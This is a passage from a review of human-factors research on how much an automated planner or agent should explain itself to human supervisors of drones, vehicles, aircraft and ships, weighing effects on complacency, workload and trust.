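In the first experiment, the map showed possible dangers on the planned route but nothing about the detour. Sixty people, with an average age of 21, completed the experiment, about 20 for each display. Three others fell asleep during their sessions.

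Wright and colleagues treated the acceptance of bad advice as a sign of complacency. According to Bhaskara, people who saw only the reason accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations than either of the other groups. Those who also saw the age of the report accepted slightly, but not significantly, fewer than those given no reason.

The advantage was much smaller across all decisions. People who saw the reason made only marginally more correct decisions than people who saw no reason, and did not differ from those who also saw the report's age. The evidence for an optimum therefore comes mainly from one kind of mistake, although preventing that kind is the supervisor's job.

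Reading the reason also seemed to take little effort. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, a dissertation on the same experiments, Wright (2016) reports that reasons did not increase workload or response time and appeared to improve performance on the secondary task. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire alone, because people who spent too long reading would probably have missed threats on the cameras.

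The group that accepted the fewest bad recommendations gave RoboLeader the lowest average trust rating, and the group that saw the age of the report gave it the highest. The differences were small, but a designer who chose the most trusted display would have chosen one with which people accepted more bad recommendations.

In the second experiment, the map also showed possible dangers on the detour. People now rejected RoboLeader's advice more often with every display, and seeing its reason had little effect on complacency. Perhaps they no longer needed the reason because they could compare the routes themselves. Adding the age of the report again made performance worse. People also decided faster, which Wright interprets as a sign that they thought less before answering.

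The age of the report did harm in both experiments, but the reason clearly helped only in the first. Comparing the two suggests that information about the surroundings can partly make up for a missing or confusing explanation. A drone supervisor who already has a weather map and a traffic feed may therefore gain less from the planner's reasons than one who sees only dots on a map.

### Too much information or one confusing item?

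Wright and colleagues had predicted that people would do best with a moderate amount of detail because more would overload them. Their results fit that prediction, but a report's age is so little information that it more likely confused people than overloaded them. The second experiment supports this view, because showing every group more on the map seemed to reduce some of the problems rather than worsen them.

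The age of a report could have helped people notice that the commander's message about the fog was more recent than RoboLeader's information, but they had to compare the times themselves while watching for threats. A line stating the conclusion, such as "the commander has since reported that the fog has cleared", might work better, even though it would take longer to read.

An earlier route-planning task gives some further support for an optimum. Bhaskara describes two experiments from 2015 in which Wright and others asked people to guide a team of soldiers between checkpoints using as few resources as possible. In the second experiment, people who saw reasons but no forecast of the resources used the least fuel, those who saw both used more, and those with only basic information used the most. Both groups with added detail spent longer at each checkpoint. Battery use did not follow the same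 pattern as fuel use, and in the first experiment, resource use did not differ at all.

Mercado and colleagues found no such decline; their participants did best with the most detail. The best level of detail therefore depends on the task.

Researchers also interpret faster decisions differently. Wright and colleagues take them as a possible sign of complacency, while Tatasciore and colleagues count faster correct decisions as a benefit. People in the pooled analysis also agreed with the agent more readily, so they may have saved some of that time by checking less.

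### What the reviews found

Bhaskara's 2017 review of five studies concluded that showing the agent's reasons generally improved decisions, but that the fullest display was not always the best. Jessie Chen, the lead author of the SAT model, co-authored all five studies, so they provide little evidence about whether other research groups would get the same results.

Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft reviewed five experiments in 2020. They found emerging evidence, according to van de Merwe and colleagues, that transparency helped people use automation accurately, but no consistent improvement as the amount of detail increased. In one experiment, measurements of pupil size also suggested an increase in workload.

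Van de Merwe and colleagues' own review is broader. In 6 of its 17 studies, people responded to an agent's proposals. Three of the six found that people became better at both accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, and one found no effect on these decisions. None found a change in workload. Response times rose in one study, fell in two and stayed the same in another. The reviewers did not calculate an average effect, because some of the studies reported few statistics or none.

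Two meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of separate studies, appeared in 2023. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, set out to measure the benefits of transparency for use in models of human performance. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite it and two earlier reviews as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

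The other meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, was less favourable. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, because if some displays help a great deal and others do harm, the average will be uncertain.

The six experiments in the 2025 analysis by Tatasciore and colleagues used the same or very similar tasks, which avoids much of this variation and makes the average easier to interpret. But they all came from one research group and involved one kind of display and one kind of agent error.

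### What an average leaves out

Pooling results by level of detail mixes different kinds of information. The most detailed display in Mercado's experiment included uncertainty about the fog, while the one in Wright's included the age of a report. An average of the two results would combine a large gain with a loss and would not describe either experiment.

A single accuracy score can also hide a change that matters to a supervisor. Suppose an agent recommends 100 plans, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. A new display raises the share of good plans that people accept from 85 to 90 per cent, but lowers the share of bad plans they reject from 70 to 60 per cent. They now make four more correct decisions on the good plans and two fewer on the bad ones, so overall accuracy rises from 82 to 84 per cent. If accepting a bad plan does five times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the new display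 is worse, because it prevents 4 units of harm and causes 10.

The choice of studies also affects what a review finds. Van de Merwe and colleagues, who wrote the broadest review, reported that none of its 17 studies had found transparency to make decisions less accurate. But they excluded technical reports and dissertations, and the 17 studies do not include Wright's convoy experiments, which are the main evidence that an added detail can do harm.

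Most of the evidence also comes from beginners. Twelve of the 17 studies used people without professional experience of the task, typically students or local residents, and only four used experts. Participants in the experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues were still improving when the experiments ended.

An experiment can find "no significant increase in workload" simply because it was too small to detect one. The studies in van de Merwe's review had between 10 and 176 participants. With 20 people in each of two groups, as in a typical comparison from the first convoy experiment, researchers would miss a medium-sized increase (*d* = 0.5) about two times in three. Several small experiments that find no increase are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, although the six pooled experiments give some reason to think a well-designed chart can reduce workload.

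*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that people's ability to use the added information may depend on how well they can control their attention. Wright also found that individual differences affected performance, trust and situation awareness in the second convoy experiment. A display that helps the average participant may therefore do little for a supervisor who is easily distracted. A company with only a few supervisors would need to test the display on them.

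## Experiments on monitoring vehicles as they move

In the experiments on choosing plans, participants judged one mission at a time. When a supervisor monitors several moving vehicles, a second drone can change course while the supervisor is still reading about the first. Experiments on monitoring can therefore test how much an explanation of one vehicle interferes with supervising the others.

### Two events at the same time

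Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied this problem with DroneResponse, a system for emergency searches. Its screen has a map of the drones and a side panel with each drone's status and camera picture. In the first version, whenever a drone changed its behaviour, a box described the event that caused the change, the drone's response, and its new speed and altitude. For example, a drone that detected mist would fly lower and slower so that its camera could still pick out people.

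The researchers first showed recordings of simulated missions to 26 students on a drone software course. When several events happened at once, 83 per cent of the students couldn't understand or check them all. The researchers then made four changes:

- A short label beside each drone on the map gave the event and the drone's response together.
- The explanation box included the video frames behind a detection.
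- A status message blinked when a drone needed a human to take control.
- The full box appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision was below a set level. Otherwise, a coloured border showed that the drone was acting by itself.

The last change gives viewers less to read, but it also removes detail when a drone is wrong but has high confidence. In one of the later test clips, a drone reported mist that wasn't there, and viewers saw only a brief explanation because the drone's confidence was high.

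In the main study, each of the 78 crowd workers watched one of five recorded missions, chosen at random, while the seven people with drone experience watched all five. Three of the missions had two events at the same time. The table gives the crowd workers' results for those three.

| Events | Explanations | Aware of both events | Mission questions answered correctly | Median workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
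| False report of mist; real person found | Brief | 64% | 39.5% | 86.0 |
| False report of mist; real person found | Detailed | 48% | 32% | 84.5 |
| Mechanical failure; new route | Detailed | 70% | 49% | 74.0 |

People usually noticed at least one event. With the brief explanations, 88 per cent were fully aware that a drone had found a person. With the detailed ones, 87 per cent were aware of the report of mist, but only 25 per cent recognised that the other drone had switched from searching to tracking. That is hard to reconcile with the 48 per cent reported to have understood both drones' actions, unless the researchers counted the change of mode separately. The experts had similar trouble. Six of the seven were aware of both drones' actions with the brief explanations. With the detailed ones, five found the person in the video but weren't sure about the other event. One expert reported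 having time to read only one drone's details.

### How strong the comparison is

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that detailed explanations reduced people's awareness when several drones needed attention. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each clip had only about 16 viewers, so a gap of 16 percentage points amounts to two or three people. Even if the length of the explanation made no difference, groups of 16 would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. Reported workload was almost the same with both versions, so it doesn't help settle the question.

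The clip with the mechanical failure also had detailed explanations, but its viewers reported less workload than viewers of the clip with brief explanations, and more of them were aware of both events. They didn't have to compare the drones' reports with the video, and the drone that needed help had a blinking status message. The amount a supervisor has to check may therefore affect awareness and workload more than the amount they have to read.

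The researchers also recommend limiting each explanation to four pieces of information, because participants correctly reported about four details on average, whatever happened in the clip. But they didn't compare explanations with three, four and six items. Participants may also have noticed details they didn't report, and a supervisor may need only one detail.

### Did explanations make people believe false reports?

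The study also concludes that explanations made automation bias worse, but it couldn't isolate their effect because every clip contained them. Its evidence is that five of the seven experts accepted the false detection, and that crowd workers scored lower when a drone was wrong. To find out whether explanations caused these errors, the researchers would have needed to show the same false detection to another group without any explanation. That group might have believed it just as often, since a drone that starts circling an object already appears to have found something.

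The study has better evidence that a second event reduces checking. When there was only one event, about 80 per cent of crowd workers looked at the drone's video or mentioned wanting to. In the two clips with both a false report of mist and a real person, most people looked at the video from at least one of the two drones, but only about 20 per cent reported looking at both. A few people who saw the detailed explanations looked at the still pictures in the box instead of the live video. The pictures were convenient, but they were a less independent check because they were the same frames that had led the drone to its conclusion.

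Participants watched recordings and couldn't send a drone home or take control of it. Their answers therefore show what they noticed but only suggest what they would have done.

### Where to look and what to read

Six of the seven experts noticed the mechanical failure and said they would have taken control as the drone requested. The blinking message drew their attention to one drone. An explanation also takes up attention, but it helps only after the supervisor has read it.

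Suppose a supervisor checks eight drones in turn and spends three seconds on each. A full round takes 24 seconds, so if a drone fails at a random moment, the supervisor looks at it an average of 12 seconds later. If the supervisor also reads one nine-second explanation per round, the average delay rises to 16.5 seconds. A blinking icon on the failed drone could cut the delay to a second or two.

The icon can blink only if the software has detected a problem. If a sensor error makes the parcel drone avoid a helicopter that isn't there, nothing triggers an alarm. Cues help supervisors respond quickly to problems the software has detected, but supervisors still have to find the others, and may look for them less if they get used to waiting for a signal.

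In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitored automated ground and aerial vehicles for hazards. Tactile signals, with or without visual ones, gave them better overall situation awareness than visual signals alone, and didn't increase their workload. Participants rated their own awareness on a questionnaire, so they may have felt more alert without noticing more.

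### An agent that suggests what to do next

Software can also direct attention by ranking the supervisor's possible actions. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated town where one person supervised six drones searching for missing people. The drones planned their own searches and raised an alert when they detected a possible person or broke down. An advising agent, trained on recordings of earlier participants, listed up to three actions that it predicted would help most, such as approving a detection or changing how high drones flew when searching a certain type of area.

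Each participant completed two 20-minute searches with the agent and two without it. With the agent, they found 20 per cent more targets and the drones scanned 26.2 per cent more of the area. People had more to look at with the agent, but it helped decide what mattered, and average workload was almost the same, at 57.5 with the agent and 58.9 without.

The increase in targets is less certain than it looks, because Barr and colleagues' p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A test for a change in either direction would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for the increase in area scanned is much stronger and would be significant under either test.

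People changed the search settings an average of 6.75 times with the agent and 2.25 times without it, and 4.25 of the changes came directly from its advice. The agent seems to have helped partly by reminding people to change the settings, which is different from helping them understand why a drone had chosen its route. The study measured success by targets and area, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed bad advice, which was the main difficulty in the experiments on choosing plans.

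In a preliminary test, the agent's messages had their own tab, separate from the drones' alerts, so operators had to remember to look for them. Operators felt under pressure to answer the drones and often missed important messages from the agent. The researchers then put both kinds of message in one list, in different colours.

### A heatmap for search-and-rescue pilots

A map can add information about the situation without adding text. *Fostering Trust Through User Interface Design in Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Ahlskog, Bahodi and colleagues, 2024) tested a heatmap with ten professionals from the Swedish police, sea rescue and other organisations. Darker colours marked places where a lost person was more likely to be, based on how far lost people had travelled in past cases. Each participant supervised two simulated missions of about ten minutes, one with the heatmap and one without.

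The paper's summary reports less workload and more trust with the heatmap, but the detailed results are weaker. Workload was only slightly lower, and the paper gives no statistical test of the difference. It also describes the mission with the heatmap as slightly more mentally demanding in one paragraph and slightly less demanding in the next. Only one of the 12 questions about trust showed a significant change. If the 12 tests were independent, there would be a 46 per cent chance of at least one significant result by luck.

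The researchers measured situation awareness by freezing the missions and asking questions, but they didn't compare the answers with and without the heatmap. Participants answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly across both missions. Only two of the ten could say how many active drones were flying over the heatmap area, although most liked having the map. Participants rated the heatmap 4.08 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint.

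The interviews give a better reason to show a heatmap. The drones flew back and forth over the whole area in parallel lines, whatever the map showed. One pilot said they would rather start at the most likely place and plan the route from there. A supervisor who saw only the route could tell that the search was orderly, but not that it left the most likely place until later. The pilot could criticise the plan without knowing how the planner worked, but could not change the route in the prototype.

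Participants also complained about the number of system messages and asked for a log of the ones they had missed. Some found it hard to concentrate on the heatmap when a drone failed. Alerts about the drones competed for their attention with useful information about the search.

### Newer experiments with several vehicles

Few multi-drone experiments since 2021 have varied the amount of explanation on the display. Most test the effect of a whole interface, the number of vehicles or a new source of information, so their results are only indirect evidence of how much detail to show.

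*FleetScape* (2026) tested a mixed-reality table on which pilots supervised 5, 10 or 15 drones. As the fleet grew, the pilots' scores for noticing facts about the mission rose from 0.65 to 0.80, but their scores for understanding those facts fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Their average workload rating rose from 4.2 to 6.3. Supervisors of large fleets might therefore gain little from more facts about each drone, and may instead need help working out what the facts mean together. The understanding scores varied a lot between pilots, and the study didn't test whether a different amount of explanation would have prevented the decline.

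Extra information can also conflict with what is already on the screen. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis by Andersson and Othman (2026), 33 people supervised an unmanned ground vehicle in video simulations while a drone flew ahead of it. Because the drone reached each place first, its picture could be out of date by the time the vehicle arrived. When the drone's information conflicted with the vehicle's, people were more likely to take control, but they didn't take significantly longer to decide. They valued the drone's view even though it conflicted with the vehicle's sensors half the time.

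Andersson and Othman propose showing the time gap between the two views. In the RoboLeader experiments, however, people made worse decisions when they saw the age of a report. A designer should test the indicator before relying on it, perhaps against a plain warning that the drone's picture is old.

### Telling drivers what a car is doing and why

Road-vehicle researchers have tested shorter explanations with people who had to act at once. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) split 64 students into four groups of 16 and put them in a driving simulator whose car braked automatically to avoid collisions. One group got no message. The other three heard that the car was braking, that there was an obstacle ahead, or both in a single sentence.

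The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions and speeding. Only the number of times drivers ran over the edge of the road differed significantly between the groups. Drivers who heard only that the car was braking did this most, an average of 2.8 times, compared with 1.1 times for those who also heard the reason. Those who heard only the reason did it less than those who heard only the action, but no less than those who heard nothing. The paper's summary leaves out the comparison between hearing the reason and hearing nothing, which matters to a designer deciding whether to add a message at all.

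Koo and colleagues also report that drivers liked the combined message least, which they attribute to overload. But the message was only seven words long, and the drivers who received it drove most safely. The scores also contradict the reported dislike. According to the paper, higher scores meant more positive feelings, yet the combined message averaged 15.6, compared with 11.8 when drivers weren't told that the car was braking. Either the description of the scale or the conclusion about which message drivers liked least must be wrong.

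How people receive an explanation may matter as much as its length. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes a race-driving experiment with four groups. One received no explanations, one received only "what" explanations, and two received both "what" and "why". Of these two, one heard both parts, while the other saw the "what" part and heard the "why" part. People who heard both improved less than expected. The researchers suggest that seeing the "what" part left people more attention for listening to the "why" part, and that uncertainty in the information was a greater burden than the amount. They formed these interpretations after seeing the results, so both need a direct test.

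### Showing passengers what the car sees and plans

In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) separated three kinds of information that cumulative experiments usually combine. They showed 216 people in the United States a video of a drive through a busy German city and asked them to imagine being passengers in an automated car. The video could include coloured outlines of the people, vehicles and signs the car had detected, predictions of what pedestrians and other vehicles would do, and arrows showing the car's planned path. Each of the eight groups saw a different combination, including one group that saw none of the three.

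The predictions caused the most problems. With them on the screen, average mental workload rose from 9.9 to 12.4 on a 20-point scale, and people complained more about clutter. Overall situation awareness, again self-rated, did not differ significantly between the groups. The planned path didn't make the car's next action feel any clearer to people, and it lowered their average trust from 3.5 to 3.1 out of 5.

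This drop in trust may have been desirable. Compared with people who saw the predictions, those who saw none thought the car recognised more pedestrians, although they had less evidence to judge by. The researchers take such results as a sign that people trust automated cars too much when they can't see any of the cars' workings.

The planned path may also be easier to understand when the display shows the objects it avoids. Among people who saw the path, those who also saw the detected objects rated their understanding of the situation higher. The detected objects made no difference for people who didn't see the path. This result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046) in a study with dozens of tests, but it fits the example of the parcel drone, whose turn east makes little sense on a map that doesn't show the helicopter.

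In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) tested 280 people with a simulation and 238 with a video of a real drive. Showing the planned path increased trust, the opposite of the 2022 result, and showing predictions of other road users' paths made people feel safer. The paths in the 2022 video were drawn by hand, while those in the 2023 video came from real prediction and planning software. This could explain the different effects on trust, but so could the traffic, the graphics or chance. Designers can't assume that showing a planned path will raise trust or that it will lower it.

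### From the car to the control room

Experiments with drivers are useful for testing messages that people must understand within a second or two. But a driver can feel the car brake without being told "car is braking", while a remote supervisor with eight drones may learn of a change only from the message. A driver who is told "obstacle ahead" can see the obstacle through the windscreen. The supervisor has to find out which vehicle the message is about, bring up its camera and allow for any delay in the picture.

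A passenger's role is less like a supervisor's. The people in the video experiments watched only one vehicle and had nothing to approve or reject. Designers can use their ratings to identify displays that are cluttered or hard to follow, but the ratings can't show whether someone would stop a bad manoeuvre, or whether reading about one vehicle would make them miss a problem with another.

Brandt et al. (2025), in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, consider how displays of detected objects could help remote assistants understand an automated vehicle and predict what it will do. One option is to draw boxes around the objects. Another is to colour every pixel that the software assigns to an object, which is closer to how the software works but covers more of the picture. A useful test for supervisors would include an object that the software has missed, because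 a person who sees boxes around everything else may not notice that one object has no box.

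## Simulator studies with controllers, pilots and ship navigators

Simulator studies come closer to a supervisor's job than experiments with recorded clips do, because participants often have to act on what they see and many do similar work for a living. The studies are expensive to run, so the groups are small, mostly 10 to 35 people.

### Supervising drones near an airport

For the fifth chapter of the 2025 dissertation, Zou simulated drone traffic around Rotterdam The Hague Airport. The 16 participants were Delft staff and students who were experts on drones or drone traffic management. Zou didn't recruit professional controllers, partly because earlier work suggested that airport controllers would be too busy to supervise drones as well, and partly because their training covers only crewed aircraft.

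The participants had to keep every drone at least one kilometre from crewed aircraft and complete the deliveries with as little delay as possible. The software planned the drones' routes and replanned them when a new crewed aircraft was about to enter the airspace. Participants could leave the routing to the software, take over a drone and give it a heading, order a drone to land, or close squares of airspace to drones.

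After ten training runs, each person completed eight measured five-minute runs. The quiet scenarios had eight drones and three crewed aircraft, and the busy ones had 16 drones and four crewed aircraft. In half of the runs, the planner failed to find a new route for one drone. Everyone completed each scenario twice, once with Informed RRT* and once with Zeta*-SIPP, a planner that searches a grid.

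Eight buttons added information to the map. All were off at the start of each run.

| Button | What it showed | How people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict on the planned route | The closest point of approach to a crewed aircraft | Used most; many people switched it on at the start |
| Conflict on the direct route | The same, if the drone flew straight to its destination | Used a lot, mainly when people thought of sending a drone straight there |
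| Waypoints | The points along the route, with arrival time and battery level | Some people switched it on at the start; others almost never did |
| Room to manoeuvre | The area that the battery and wind allowed | Mostly when the planner failed |
| Explored space | The places and partial routes the planner had tried | Mostly when the planner failed |
| Wind | Its speed and direction | A glance before stepping in, then off again |
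| Airspace grid | The squares that people could close | Used least |
| Search process | A step-by-step replay of the search | Opened in 8 of 128 runs |

People could also click on a closest point of approach to see the predicted distance and time. All 16 did this more often for the planned route than for the direct one. The forecast is useful because crewed aircraft fly so much faster than drones that it is hard to judge by eye how close the two will come. It also takes up only a single cross on the map, which turns red if the predicted distance is under a kilometre. The 24 operators who answered Zou and Borst's questionnaire had also rated this forecast among the most useful items.

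Planner failures significantly changed how long people displayed the main kinds of information, but doubling the number of drones did not. After a failure, people looked at how far the battery would take the drone and where the planner had already searched, often to decide what to try next. In one failure, every branch to the left had stopped short because of a headwind, which suggested steering the drone to the right.

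The map often already showed why the planner had failed. Some people were puzzled when the planner gave up on a drone, then noticed that a new crewed aircraft had appeared and would cross the drone's route. A message in the corner of the screen had announced the aircraft, but people watching the map often missed the message. Zou concludes that highlighting such changes on the map may explain a failure better than showing the planner's search.

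With either planner, 15 of the 16 participants resolved the failure in the quiet scenario. In the busy one, where the drone conflicted with two aircraft, 11 resolved it with Zeta*-SIPP and 12 with Informed RRT*. Some participants took control of the drone, handed it back in the hope of a new route, and had to take over again when the planner still couldn't find one. The screen didn't show whether the planner had found a solution. Zou suggests that the software keep looking and notify the supervisor when it finds a route, which would take one line of text.

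Workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire was lowest with eight drones and no failure, and highest with 16 drones and one failure. It didn't differ significantly between eight drones with a failure and 16 drones without one.

In the busy scenario with a failure, people also reported less workload with Informed RRT* (p = 0.044), and ten of the 16 preferred it overall. Zou thinks the planner's search tree gave them better hints about where to steer. But the workload difference would not be significant after correcting for comparing the planners in four scenarios. The planners also behaved differently. As a drone's battery runs down, the area it can reach shrinks, and the same number of random samples becomes more likely to find a path. Retrying may therefore have worked better with Informed RRT*, regardless of what the display showed.

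The experiment shows what people choose to look at, which is weaker evidence than comparing their results with and without each item. Every participant had all eight buttons, so Zou can't say how many conflicts they would have missed without seeing the closest point of approach. The planner also reported its failures, so the experiment didn't test whether people would notice a bad plan that the software didn't flag.

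### Three European projects on air traffic control

SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, funded three projects, ARTIMATION, MAHALO and TAPAS, on software that helps controllers resolve conflicts, in which aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The projects showed controllers quite different information about the same task.

ARTIMATION used a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate solutions, keeps mostly the best ones, alters and combines them, and repeats. The algorithm scored each solution on how long any conflict lasted, how far the aircraft flew and how many instructions the controller had to give. The simplest display showed the chosen routes, the instructions and the smallest distance between the aircraft. A second display added a heat map, with green areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would cause a conflict. The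 third presented the solution as a story in steps, sometimes with an alternative, and showed what the controller would have to do if they delayed.

*Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's first test of the displays, a one-hour simulation with nine controllers. According to Zou and Borst, the controllers preferred to see only the solution because time was short. They thought explanations would help in initial training, but that during real work the software should hide them until someone asks for them.

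The larger test in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) had 11 experienced controllers, most of whom now worked as instructors, and 10 students about to finish their training. Participants watched traffic for 45 seconds, studied the proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew the solution they would use. All 11 experienced controllers preferred to see only the solution, mainly because it let them decide faster. When asked which display they would use in future, six students chose the solution only, three the heat map and one the story.

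The experienced controllers complained that the heat map could cover important information on the radar screen, and that studying the story took so long that it might distract them from other traffic. Most participants also felt they didn't need the software's help with conflicts between only two aircraft.

The explanations also don't seem to have improved understanding, which was their main purpose. When people rated how well they understood why the software had proposed a solution, the averages for easy conflicts were 4.33 out of 5 with the solution only, 4.33 with the heat map and 4.22 with the story. For hard conflicts, all three averages were 3.44. Nearly all the averages in the published tables are multiples of one-ninth, so they probably come from the nine controllers in the first test. For the 21 people in the second test, Hurter and colleagues report that combined ratings of understanding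 were significantly higher with the solution only than with the story. Both tests measured understanding only by participants' own ratings.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the 21 participants, estimated workload from electrical activity in the brain. Workload was lower with the heat map than with the solution only (p = 0.034) for both experienced controllers and students, although the difference was small compared with the differences between people. The controllers may have preferred the plainer display even though it made them work slightly harder.

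Cartocci and colleagues also report that people were more willing to use the software with the heat map, but the 2024 paper reports the opposite. The measure in both papers combined the same two questions, about wanting to use the tool in future and liking its interface, so unless the analyses used different responses, one paper has the result reversed. In the interviews, every experienced controller chose the solution only, which fits the 2024 paper better.

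The MAHALO project tested whether controllers care more about the explanation or the advice. It planned to examine outcomes including understanding, trust, acceptance and workload, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. The researchers first recorded how each controller resolved conflicts. In the main simulations, with about 35 controllers in total, the advice matched the controller's own style, the group's average or a calculated optimum. The simplest of the three displays showed the proposed speed and heading as a line. The second added a diagram of the possible solutions, and the third added a written explanation to both.

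Controllers responded better to advice that kept aircraft as far apart as the controllers usually kept them, while the type of display had no overall effect on their responses. In Zou and Borst's summary, controllers accepted personalised advice more easily than transparent advice.

Acceptance is a poor goal by itself, because software that copies a supervisor's habits also copies their mistakes. For example, a supervisor who always sends drones round the north side of a hospital will accept a northern route even when a crane is standing there.

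In an earlier project, controllers sometimes rejected their own previous solutions when they mistakenly believed that these came from automation. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors*, investigated three possible reasons with 14 controllers: how consistently people solve the same problem, bias about the source of the advice, and how the display presents the advice. If bias about the source is part of the reason, explaining the route better may do little to overcome it.

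TAPAS used panels and tables to show the geometry and severity of each conflict, the suggested solutions and their expected outcomes. This operational information seemed to be enough for controllers to trust the system. However, as Zou points out, the project did not explore how to show the algorithm's inner workings, so it can't establish whether controllers would have benefited from seeing them.

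### Ship navigators and a rerouting task

The clearest evidence that professionals can benefit from more detail comes from a study of ship navigators. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and shallow water. The experiment used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency, which differed in what they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

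Situation awareness improved with more transparency, and workload did not increase. But when the display included the system's reasoning, navigators took longer to understand what it had decided and what it would do. The researchers therefore caution developers about using the same approach when time is critical.

Complex traffic made the task harder and slower at every level of transparency, but it didn't reduce the navigators' comprehension of the system's reasoning when they had enough detail. This is a reason not to simply remove detail from the display when traffic builds up, because a supervisor may need the reasons most when the situation is hard to read. Whether they have the extra seconds depends on how soon they must act. Two ships on the open sea may take many minutes to meet, while a drone may have less than one before it reaches a helicopter.

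The order of information may also matter. Berning (2021), in *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, modified a display for rerouting aircraft to show the limits that guided its path planner. One version started with the system's goal and then added its physical consequences, while the other reversed the order. With more transparency, the ten participants understood the planner's decisions better and felt that they did. Starting with the goal worked better for questions about the planner's overall strategy, while starting with the physical details was more useful for predicting why it would make particular choices.

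The traffic in Berning's study didn't move, so reading didn't make participants lose track of anything. The result is similar to those of the untimed quizzes. Berning recommends repeating the test with moving traffic and urgent situations.

### What airline pilots stopped checking

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, tested a NASA planner that recommends where an aircraft should land when it can't reach its destination. Twelve airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 flight hours, each acted as a ground operator. In each of six scenarios, they had to divert six aircraft under time pressure.

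One display showed only the recommended airport and runway and basic details such as the distance. A second added the chance of landing on the first attempt. A third also gave the reasons for that figure, such as conditions on the approach. With every display, the pilots could look up the weather reports and charts that the planner had used.

Pilots checked this source material for 62 to 65 per cent of the aircraft when they saw only the recommendation, and for 28 to 44 per cent when they also saw the chance of success, with or without the reasons. If the recommended landing was low-risk, they looked into other airports 74 per cent of the time with the recommendation alone, and 37 or 38 per cent of the time when they also saw the chance of success. If it was high-risk, they looked for alternatives about three-quarters of the time with every display. This makes sense, because a pilot who reads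 that a landing has a 55 per cent chance of success has a good reason to look for somewhere better.

Showing a single number had nearly all the effect on how much pilots checked, and it took much less time to read. Adding the reasons made almost no difference to checking, although pilots' trust was highest when they saw the reasons. The paper's summary also reports that pilots agreed with the planner more often when they saw more detail, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

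It's unclear whether the drop in checking was good or bad. The planner always recommended the option it estimated to be best, so the pilots saved time without missing a better one. If one of the probabilities had been badly wrong, pilots who didn't look at the weather would probably have been less likely to notice. An operator who adds a risk figure to a drone display should therefore test the display with some wrong figures.

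### Why professionals may want less

Experienced controllers can learn a lot from a little information because they already know the traffic. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) describe sessions in which controllers thought aloud while watching two software agents direct simulated flights. Hawk, the simpler agent, marked the aircraft that it predicted could come too close to a selected flight. In one case it marked an aircraft even though the faster of the two was catching up by only 12 knots, too slowly to matter. The controllers needed only the mark to recognise that the agent was being too cautious, but a newcomer could have thought the same mark reasonable.

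The other agent, Falcon, displayed its plans for the selected flight and all relevant aircraft. Controllers saw some value in having complete plans, but one called the display "a lot to interpret". The findings are preliminary, and the controllers were only watching. Someone who also had to run the sector would have had less time to interpret Falcon's plans.

Professionals also tend to have their own solution before they read the software's. The experienced controllers in the ARTIMATION study kept comparing the two, using their own as the benchmark, whereas students gave both equal weight. If the two solutions match, there is little to explain. Cartocci and colleagues cite research finding that controllers value explanations mainly when they disagree with the software or have to document a decision.

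However, some of the experienced controllers in the ARTIMATION study said that they would need more information and training on how the algorithm worked before they could trust it. They wanted to learn this in training or a debriefing rather than while handling traffic. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) similarly recommends giving controllers information when there are no conflicts and they have less to do. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes another agent, with a replay that lets controllers and instructors step through each conflict and the agent's response after a session.

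A drone company's supervisors may not resemble the experienced controllers. A flight coordinator without a pilot certificate may be closer to the students, who found all three ARTIMATION displays more acceptable than the controllers did and trusted the proposed solutions more. Such a coordinator may need more explanation than a veteran but be less likely to challenge it.

### Preferring less and doing better with less

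Controllers' preference for plain displays is strong evidence about which displays they would use willingly, but much weaker evidence about which would keep aircraft apart. People can dislike a display because it slows them down, and the delay may be what makes them notice a mistake. They may also underestimate what they miss when a display shows them less.

Familiarity could also explain part of the preference. The solution-only display resembled the tools controllers already used, while they had only brief training on the heat map and the story. Hurter and colleagues suggest that this may have biased the experienced controllers. After a month of practice, the controllers might change their minds, or they might still find that the map gets in the way.

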